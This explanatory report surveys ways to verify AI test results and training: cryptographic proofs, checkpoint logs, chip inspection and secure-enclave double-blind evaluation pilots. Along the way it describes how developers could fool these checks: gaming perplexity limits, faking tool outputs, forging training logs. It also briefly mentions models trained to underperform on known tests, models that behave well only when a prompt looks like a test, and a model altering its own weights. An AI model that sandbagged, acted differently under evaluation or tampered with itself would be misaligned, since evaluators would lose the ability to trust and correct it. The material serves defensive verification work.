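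A low enough total loss guarantees a minimum test score. Suppose the 50 pathogen questions are multiple choice, with single-letter answers. Each time the model gives the correct letter a probability of one half or less, the loss grows by at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Six such questions would add at least 6 ln 2 (about 4.16). So if the developer proves a total loss below 6 ln 2, the correct letter must have been the model's top choice on at least 45 questions. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model could choose 45 correct letters with low probabilities and have a much higher loss.

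The auditor also sets a range of acceptable results before seeing the outcome, which requires knowing roughly how large a meaningful difference is. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference their number format is precise enough to show. The same protocol can test whether a model has memorized a particular document, because an unusually low loss on the document suggests that it was in the training data.

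For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, the reported proving time was 131 seconds on an A100, and verification took less than half a second. Proofs for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights took 41 to 59 seconds to generate and were 17 to 20 MiB in size. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-weight model. Proving the training process itself would take far more computation.

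Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof, however. They measured each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times, weighted by how often each model uses each operation. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The totals leave out any operation they didn't cover, and a full run might lose more time moving data between steps. The timings also apply only when nothing else is using the GPU. When other users were active, the same work sometimes took up to 70 times as long. The 131 seconds are therefore best read as an estimate of what a finished system could achieve under good conditions.

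### Perplexity as a provable measure

Anyone who knows the loss can work out the perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three positions, the total loss is ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8, or 4.16. The average is 1.39, and the perplexity is *e*<sup>1.39</sup> = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

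In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models may surpass people, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested perplexity as a possible measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A protocol like zkLLMPoT would let a company prove its model's perplexity on a text chosen by an inspector without handing over the weights. Anthropic had already mentioned checking agreements about the pace of AI development as one possible use of FlashProve.

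Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Kaplan added that a limit might lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error rather than by predicting text.

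A cryptographic proof doesn't resolve these objections, and the one about gaming is especially serious. A company that wants to stay within a limit has a reason to make its model look worse. For example, it could halve all the model's token scores before turning them into probabilities. The most likely token would stay the same at every position, but its probability would fall, and the model's perplexity would usually rise. The company could reverse the change whenever it used the model. The proof would be valid, since the committed model does have that perplexity, but it wouldn't show whether the company had kept a better model out of the test.

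### What a whole test would cost

Suppose evaluators want proofs for 1,000 transcripts of 2,048 tokens each, from a model with 13 billion weights. zkLLM takes 803 seconds per transcript, so the full set would take about 223 GPU-hours. With 100 GPUs, the proofs would be ready in a little over two hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $450.

One proof covering a whole 2,000-token answer takes about 13 minutes. Assuming a separate proof for every token gives a much higher estimate, since at 803 seconds per token the same answer would take 18 and a half days.

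The newer systems would cut the cost further. The 1,000 transcripts contain about 2 million tokens, which FlashProve would take a little more than five hours to prove on one H100, at its published speed for a much larger model. All these figures leave out some work, such as the additional proof for the score and hiding the questions. Even if that work tripled the total cost, a large AI company could easily afford it.

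If a public service received a million requests of the same size each day, it would need about 9,300 GPUs running around the clock to prove its replies with zkLLM. Even with FlashProve, proving every reply would require many times more hardware than running the model. Customers also expect an answer within seconds, whereas evaluators can wait until the next day for a proof. The developer can therefore run the model at normal speed for an evaluation, save the data and make the proofs later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". A public service could do the same to avoid delaying its replies, but it would still need the extra hardware.

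### Tests in which the model uses tools

The 1,000 transcripts above could come from a question-and-answer test. Many tests of dangerous abilities instead let the model act as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. In a hacking test, for example, the model might spend hours trying to break into a server the evaluators set up.

Such transcripts can be very long. At its usual speed per token, zkLLM would take about 109 hours to prove a run of a million tokens. In practice it would take much longer, because a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, and that part of the work grows a hundredfold when the text is ten times as long. A million-token run also far exceeds Attestable's limit of 16,000 tokens. Xia and colleagues list one system designed for agents, zkAgent (2026), which proves a whole transcript at once, but its published speed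 of 0.3 seconds per token is for GPT-2 and 512 tokens.

The other difficulty is that the proof covers only the model, and a faster prover would not change that. Tool outputs are treated as part of the model's input, so the proof does not check whether they are real. A developer could insert a false line into the transcript reporting that the server had returned its password file. The model's next words would follow correctly from that line, and the proof would be valid even though the break-in never happened.

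To rule this out, the evaluators could run the server themselves and sign each response, so that the proof could include a check of the signatures. Alternatively, the developer could prove the server's behavior as well, using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on secret input. This would work best for small, self-contained programs and wouldn't work for a live website run by someone else. So a claim that a model can answer 50 questions correctly is much easier to prove than a claim that it can carry out an attack.

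### Cheaper checks

Evaluators who can accept less certainty can save money in several ways, such as asking for proofs of only some transcripts. The developer commits to all 1,000, the evaluators choose 50 at random, and the developer proves those. This takes about 11 GPU-hours on zkLLM instead of 223. If the developer faked 100 of the transcripts, the chance that the evaluators would choose none of them is less than half a percent. If it faked only one, they would miss it 95% of the time.

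Sampling is therefore good enough for a claim about an average score, where a few fake transcripts make little difference. It is a poor way to check a claim that depends on two or three alarming transcripts, but the developer can prove those in full. The evaluators learn no more about the weights or the unproved transcripts than they would from a complete set of proofs.

Another approach is for someone with a copy of the weights to run the model again and compare the results, which requires no proof. The provider can make the comparison more sensitive by supplying an activation fingerprint, a compressed record of the numbers inside the model as it produced the reply. The checker has to allow for small rounding differences between runs, so a careful cheater might avoid detection by keeping deviations within that allowance. Xia and colleagues describe the guarantee as statistical rather than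 cryptographic.

Such checks take about as much computation as running the model, or less if the checker repeats only a sample. They suit open models, such as when a customer wants to know whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises. For a secret model, the checker would need a copy of the weights, so the developer would again have to trust an auditor. The same problem arises when several companies run the same computation and a referee resolves any disagreement. This method needs only one honest company, but all of them must have the model.

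*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from systems that already hide the user's text from the provider, using secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption. Checking that the provider ran the right model then takes only a few extra tokens. However, the total computation is small only for someone who already uses private inference, which itself requires a lot of computation. According to the paper, the possible attacks depend on which privacy method the provider uses. For the pathogen test, where the developer needs to convince people who were not part of the exchange, a full proof taking a few hundred GPU-hours seems a better use of the money.

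## Proving how a model was trained: what the measurements show

A proved test score doesn't show how the model acquired the ability being tested. In the pathogen case, a developer that wanted new rules to slow its competitors could train a model on virology papers and laboratory protocols, test it and announce the alarming result. Both the score and the proof would be valid. The zkLLMPoT protocol certifies a finished model rather than its training, so it prevents the developer from training on the exact test questions but not from training on the subject.

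Other developers and governments need to know how the model got the dangerous ability. If it arose in ordinary training on general text, similar models from other companies probably have it too. If the developer planted it, the result is weak evidence about any other model. The ability's origin doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether this model is dangerous, since a thief could misuse the ability either way.

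A proof of training is evidence that a model came from a declared training procedure on declared data. To rule out planting, the proof would have to cover the model's whole history, and someone would also have to check that the declared data was ordinary. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large language model.

### What the prover has to show at each step

Training repeats a short cycle thousands or millions of times. Take a model with a single weight, 3, which it multiplies by the input to get its prediction. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 10.

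1. In the forward pass, the model predicts 3 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low. The loss, here the square of the error, is 16.
2. The backward pass works out how the loss would change if the weight changed. This number, the gradient, is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so a larger weight would reduce the loss.
3. The update moves the weight a small distance in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, and the prediction rises to 7.6.

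The prover must show that all three calculations are right, that the example came from the committed dataset, and that the next step starts from 3.8. Without the last check, a developer could swap in a different model partway through training.

In a transformer, the backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so sumcheck and lookup tables work for it too. But it takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the prover must also commit to all the gradients. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

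A prover can cover a whole reply with a single forward pass, but training has no such shortcut because each step uses the weights that the previous step produced. The total work therefore grows with the number of steps. The waiting time doesn't have to grow too, at least when each step has its own proof, because a developer that saved the weights after every step could prove many steps at once on different GPUs.

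### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). In such a proof, a model's owner shows that it trained the model to specification without revealing the model or the data. General-purpose proof systems are far too slow for this, so Garg and colleagues combined two more specialized techniques. According to Liang and colleagues, early practical protocols were mostly limited to demonstration models such as logistic regression, which has one weight per input and no layers.

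*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for networks with many layers. After each training step, the prover shows that the step was correct and that the proof for all the earlier steps was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the entire run, and however long the run, it is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check. For an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, trained on 16 images per step, the preprint reports that generating the proof takes 22 minutes a step. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes, presumably from a later version. At 15 minutes a step, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take about 33 days.

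*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a proving time of less than a second per training step for a network of the same size. Its prover runs on a GPU and handles many layers and steps together instead of one after another.

Two other systems prove more specific things about training. One of them, Confidential-DPproof, covers differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example by capping its gradient and adding random noise. In principle, a handful of planted documents could teach a model trained this way very little. But Liang and colleagues give the proving time as around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

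ZKAudit lets a developer commit to its data and weights, prove that the weights came from training on the data, and then answer an auditor's questions about either with further proofs. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents in the dataset mention a certain virus and learn only the number. ZKAudit does nearly what the pathogen case requires, but at a far smaller scale.

For large language models, researchers have concentrated on proving fine-tuning, particularly low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 together hold 65,536, and only these change during training. The prover still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the frozen weights, so the work of proving doesn't shrink in proportion to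 the number of trained weights.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system now called VeriLoRA and tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Committing to all the intermediate values took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than 4 seconds.

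A second system, VFT, produces one proof for a whole fine-tuning run. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the verifier sees fingerprints of the starting model and the dataset, along with the full training recipe, including the rule for choosing random numbers.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | image network, 10 million weights | 15–22 min | 250–367 hours |
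| zkDL | network with 10 million weights | under 1 s | under 17 min |
| VeriLoRA, with commitments | language model, 3 billion weights | 4.6 min | 77 hours |
| VeriLoRA, with commitments | language model, 13 billion weights | 13.4 min | 223 hours |
| VFT, on 2–4 GPUs | language model, size not reported | 17–31 s | 5–9 hours |

At $2 per GPU-hour, proving 1,000 VeriLoRA steps on the largest model would cost about $450, so proving a small fine-tuning job is affordable. However, each of those steps used a single text, and developers usually train on many texts per step.

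Such a proof would be most informative if the developer had started from a public model that others had already tested, because outsiders would then know exactly what the developer had added. If the starting model is secret, the ability may already have been in it, and the proof would also have to cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that proving this stage with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion.

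Rounding to whole numbers is also a bigger problem for proving training than for proving a single reply, because small differences carry over from one training step to the next, and the rounded model and the original end up with different weights. A developer would have to train the whole-number version from the start. Otherwise, the proof would describe the training of a model the developer doesn't use.

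### Checkpoint logs and how forgers beat them

Developers routinely save a model's weights at intervals during training. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses these checkpoints as evidence. The developer gives the verifier the checkpoints and the data used between them. To save work, the verifier repeats only the segments of training in which the weights changed most. It runs each segment from the checkpoint at its start and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end, allowing for small rounding differences.

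Jia and colleagues, who had ownership disputes in mind, argued that a thief who had only the final weights would need as much computation to invent a log as to train the model. Zhang and colleagues published the first successful counterexample in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Fang, Jia and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this attack depended on settings that a careful verifier would avoid. Their own attacks, which they tested on image-recognition networks, don't depend on those settings and need much less computation.

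A forger can exploit the tolerance for rounding by inventing a log whose every step stays within it, without training anything. A forger who knows the rule for choosing segments can also steer the verifier toward segments that will pass. Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance proportional to the size of each step stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and concluded that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how training works.

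The developer in the pathogen case would be harder to catch than a thief, because it has the real log to start from and might be willing to use more computation on a forgery than it used for training.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to check a developer's training log. They noticed that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. If the log is genuine, each checkpoint should show the effect for the data that the developer declared for the segment just before it. Their protocol derives the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so that the developer can't choose them to suit a false log.

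The new tests were tried on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. They added 1.3% to the training computation and detected logs spliced together from two runs, logs with invented checkpoints, and logs that listed data the model had not been trained on.

Planting is the opposite case, in which the model has seen data that the log leaves out. The verifier can't test the model on texts it doesn't know about, but extra data makes the weights move further than they should, so repeating the segment reveals the mismatch. However, the smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one segment, or roughly 25 million tokens, while the answers to fifty pathogen questions, at 200 tokens each, total only 10,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and inserted backdoors. A developer that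 wanted to plant a broad knowledge of virology would probably need far more text, which would increase the risk of detection.

The method also requires the verifier to see the data and the weights. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which much of the data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system in which a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of a fine-tuning run. The company doing the training first records fingerprints of its checkpoints on a blockchain, so it can't adapt them to the committee's choice. The committee then compares gradients rather than weights, with a tolerance based on honest runs on ten GPUs. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. That attack got past both proof-of-learning and the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting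 each. Checking added 14.3% to the computation.

OVIG is meant for customers who pay someone else to train a model, and it fits the pathogen case badly. The committee sees the data it checks. It checks only a sample, so the system also relies on a deposit that a cheating company would lose. A developer trying to influence legislation might be willing to lose that deposit.

### Inspecting the chips

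All these methods rely on the developer to disclose the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme to find runs that a developer does not disclose. At random moments, each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each fingerprint with a training log. To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides would check the logs on an isolated computer cluster that both trust.

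Suppose an undeclared run used 1% of a company's chips for 30 days, and each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average. Each chip in the run would then have a 95% chance of holding at least one fingerprint from it, and inspectors who examined 241 random chips would have a 90% chance of finding such a fingerprint. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

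The scheme has not been built, and it depends on a reliable way to detect false training logs, which Shavit left as an open problem. It would also be unlikely to catch planting. A ten-minute fine-tuning job on one chip would have only a 0.07% chance of leaving a fingerprint on that chip, and a developer could use an ordinary gaming computer instead.

Other designs would build the monitoring into the hardware. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), by Petrie and colleagues, adds a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor all the instructions and data going in and out, so it could keep a record of training that the owner couldn't alter.

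In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. On-chip metering, the category that includes FlexHEG, falls into the third group, which means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip, and an attacker who defeated the processor would defeat the whole system. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become common enough.

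A meter that only counts operations would also be of little use against planting. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights on 2 million tokens takes around 10<sup>17</sup> operations, a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A record of the training data would be more useful, but someone would still have to inspect it.

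Ansari also counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. That seems right for pre-training, but for fine-tuning it underrates VeriLoRA, a working prototype with public code.

### Proving pre-training as it runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a proof of pre-training could be affordable without new chips. In their design, the developer first publishes fingerprints of the training recipe, the dataset and the starting weights. At every training step, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results. The auditor's devices record fingerprints of the messages between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

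The auditor then picks random training steps. For each one, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step and proves in a zkVM that a random selection of the results is correct. The proof covers the actual floating-point operations, so there is no separate whole-number model. Because it checks only a sample, it can miss rare errors. A check of 4,605 random entries in a matrix product has a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup> of missing every error if 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are wrong.

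The design also lets the developer commit to limits in advance. In the pathogen case, the developer could promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a set share of the training data as virology, and later prove this from random samples. Outsiders would get some assurance that the data was ordinary without seeing it, though the sampling would almost certainly miss a few dozen planted documents.

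Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the extra cost comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same result each time. A proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

The complete system has not been built yet, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a network with at least a million weights, which the paper describes as never demonstrated. Kaizen and zkDL had already done this with whole numbers, so the claim can be true only for floating-point arithmetic.

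The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which are serious gaps because many leading models use both. Because the design covers only pre-training, a developer could still plant an ability afterwards. Ruling that out would require accounting for every change between the last pre-training checkpoint and the model that took the test. VFT-style proofs could cover the fine-tuning, but no system described here could yet cover a reinforcement-learning stage without showing the data to someone.

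## Secure enclaves for joint testing: prototypes and pilots

A secure enclave runs a model normally, so it avoids the heavy computation that cryptographic proofs require. It also lets a developer and an evaluator test a model together while the developer keeps the weights private and the evaluator keeps the questions private. Researchers call this a double-blind evaluation.

Test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of this in about half of the 31 models they examined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed enclaves as a substitute for a third party that both sides would have to trust with everything. Since then, researchers have built a prototype, and AI companies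 have run two pilots with outside evaluators.

### How the two sides check an enclave

Before anyone sends secret data to an enclave, the hardware and the verifier go through six steps:

1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
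2. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test, and a change to any layer changes its hash.
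4. The processor signs a report that lists these hashes. This is the attestation. It also contains a random number that the verifier has just sent, which rules out an old recording, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To find the expected hashes, the verifier compiles the published source code. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file.
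6. If every hash matches, the verifier uses the enclave's public key to open an encrypted connection and sends the data. If any hash differs, the verifier sends nothing.

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the evaluators both act as verifiers in steps 5 and 6.

Without a reproducible build, the biologists would know that the enclave was running some fixed program but not which one. They don't have to compile the code themselves, because if even one honest person compiles it, gets a different hash and publishes the mismatch, everyone will know that someone has swapped the software. The attestation also includes a fresh public key. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an enclave running the correct program and collect the secret data on another machine.

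A large model also needs a GPU, which is a separate chip with its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to include it. The GPU can have its own enclave, as NVIDIA's H100 does, or the system can attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's enclave. In the first case, the main processor can encrypt the data again before passing it to the GPU, and the verifier then needs an attestation for each chip.

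Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An enclave's operating system has to run without remote logins, a keyboard or a screen, because an administrator could otherwise log in after attestation and change the program. Attestation also doesn't cover files that the system loads after the software is hashed. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), such a gap could have let an insider at Meta run malicious code in WhatsApp's enclave.

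### Whom they still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its certification keys safe. They also have to trust the processor's lowest layers of software, since the manufacturer keeps the source code secret and nobody else can rebuild it. Two features limit the risk from this software. It is the same for every customer, so a data center can't install a special version for one test. The signing key also depends on the software's version number, so a data center can't hide that a machine is running an outdated version.

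*Double Blind Evals* argues that cheating would require the cloud provider and the manufacturer to collude. This is true only as long as nobody finds a way to break the enclave, and researchers have broken several. The provider and the manufacturer must also be separate companies, and neither can be the developer under test.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which people who took no part in a test can check its result. It has three stages:

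- Preparation: if the model is too big for the enclave, the developer loads it into a first enclave that compresses it. This enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
- Audit: the developer and the auditor each check a fresh enclave and send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model inside a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, which goes into a public log.
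- Use: a customer sends prompts to another enclave, which stops if the hash of its model doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

The third stage prevents the developer in the pathogen case from testing its virology model and selling a different one. The public log would also let a foreign government check the signed score without taking part in the test.

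The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon was both the cloud provider and the hardware vendor. These enclaves had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, ToxicChat (which checks for toxic replies), and a summarization test. They then repeated the tests without an enclave.

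| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, one GPU, less rounding | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine to get the same four cores. The paper reports a total cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The figures in its table give a ratio of about 48 for the enclave.

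Most of this cost comes from the missing GPU, so it is a poor guide to the cost of newer enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a GPU to have an overhead of about 5 times, but later measurements are only a few percent for ordinary use. zkLLM would need 223 GPU-hours to prove the 1,000 transcripts in the earlier example. At the speed of the GPU in the table, a model with 8 billion weights could process the same 2 million tokens in under three hours for about $2.50. Even allowing for zkLLM's larger model, an enclave is much cheaper than a proof.

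Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But an attacker who breaks any one enclave can steal the weights and the questions. For a test on pathogens, where a leak could do more harm than a wrong score, a single well-guarded enclave is probably better.

### The 2024 pilot: GPT-2 and five rows of biology

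The prototype did not need approval from the lawyers and security staff of outside organizations. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without seeing it, had experience working with such organizations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to study the video site Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their code using made-up data, and Dailymotion approved the code and let it run on the real records. They found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, but they could only study data the company already had.

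In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) to pilot a test for cases where the evaluator has secret data of its own. GPT-2, a public model then five years old, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's confidential questions.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how the joint test worked in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each organization set up a server with its real file and a mock version. A researcher at either organization could write the evaluation code using the mocks and submit it with rules for who could use the data and receive the results. Both organizations read and signed the code. The enclave then fetched the real files over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. It ran on a Microsoft cloud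 machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

With everyone on one call, the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including the time to write and approve it. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Neither figure is much evidence of how long a larger model would take, and the organizers did not claim otherwise, because they were testing how two organizations reach an agreement. The computing overhead of less than 5% that they mention does not come from the pilot.

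The pilot also left AISI's evaluation code visible to Anthropic and the model's whole architecture visible to the researcher. Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and that only engineering remained. Trask and colleagues were more cautious and wanted further research on hiding the architecture and on whether the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal a model's secrets. The pilot couldn't test the timing question because it used only one GPU.

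### The 2026 pilot: Gemini and secret prompts

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are not public. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, tested the model first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the MLCommons consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined again provided the software.

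The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, sets out a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test. They agree to work together.
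2. One of them rents and starts a GPU enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practice on. With a standard interface, they can skip this.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code, and can black out the parts of the code that it wants to hide.
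6. Each side receives the other's code, together with evidence that the hidden parts follow a rule described below. It then approves or rejects the test.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.

The rule in step 6 addresses a problem that the 2024 pilot left unsolved. An evaluator who can't read the developer's code can't tell whether it sends the prompts out of the enclave, and a developer who can't read the evaluator's code can't tell whether it sends out the weights. *Double Blind Evals* starts from the observation that even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and that the secret is how the company combines them.

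Hidden code may therefore call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two tables is allowed because it can't send data anywhere, but one that opens a network connection is not. Software checks the hidden lines against the list. The evaluator doesn't learn what those lines compute, but knows that they can't send the prompts out.

This protects secrecy but does little to expose other kinds of cheating. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any neural network, including a weaker model than the one advertised, or one that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. *Double Blind Evals* also doesn't describe a way to link the weights in the enclave to the model Google's customers use. The third stage of Attestable Audits would provide such a link.

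### What the pilot left unchecked

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges three departures from its own design.

First, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running Gemini or have it all checked against the list of approved functions. The code contains proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work for this project. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

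The operating system in the enclave also had no fully reproducible build. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the code and get the same file, and the evaluators had to accept the published hashes.

Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Ideally, each side would check the chip's signature itself, without relying on a central service.

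These departures matter more in combination because Google developed the model, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect, ran the data center, and verified the attestation. The enclave was supposed to hide the evaluators' prompts from Google, but the evaluators had to rely largely on Google for that protection. The pilot offered reasonable protection against prompts accidentally entering training data, but much less against a company determined to read them. Renting the enclave from another cloud provider and checking the chip makers' signatures directly would remove much of this dependence. The 2024 pilot had already used a cloud provider that was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

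The technical report, the announcement by Isaac and colleagues, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* give no scores for Gemini on the weapons prompts, no number of prompts, no running time and no measured slowdown. The technical report cites an overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. People from the participating organizations wrote all three accounts.

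The description "frontier-class" is also generous. Flash-Lite is a small, fast model from a family that Google released in 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) gives the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro as its example of a Google frontier model. Still, a company placed secret weights in an enclave with prompts it couldn't read, which nobody had achieved in 2024. Two evaluators with sensitive material were willing to take part.

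*Double Blind Evals* suggests that enclaves might one day help with tests of highly capable models. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This would require more than the procedure described above, which hashes each layer as it loads and would not detect a later change in memory.

### Who reads the answers

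In the general design for double-blind evaluations, the evaluator receives only overall scores. In the AILuminate test, however, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and its staff judged them. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

It makes sense to have people read the replies to open-ended prompts, because a simple answer key can't be used to judge whether a reply is harmful. But human review brings back part of the problem enclaves are supposed to solve. In the pathogen case, the biologists would have a file of dangerous answers, and everyone else would have to trust them to judge it honestly and store it safely.

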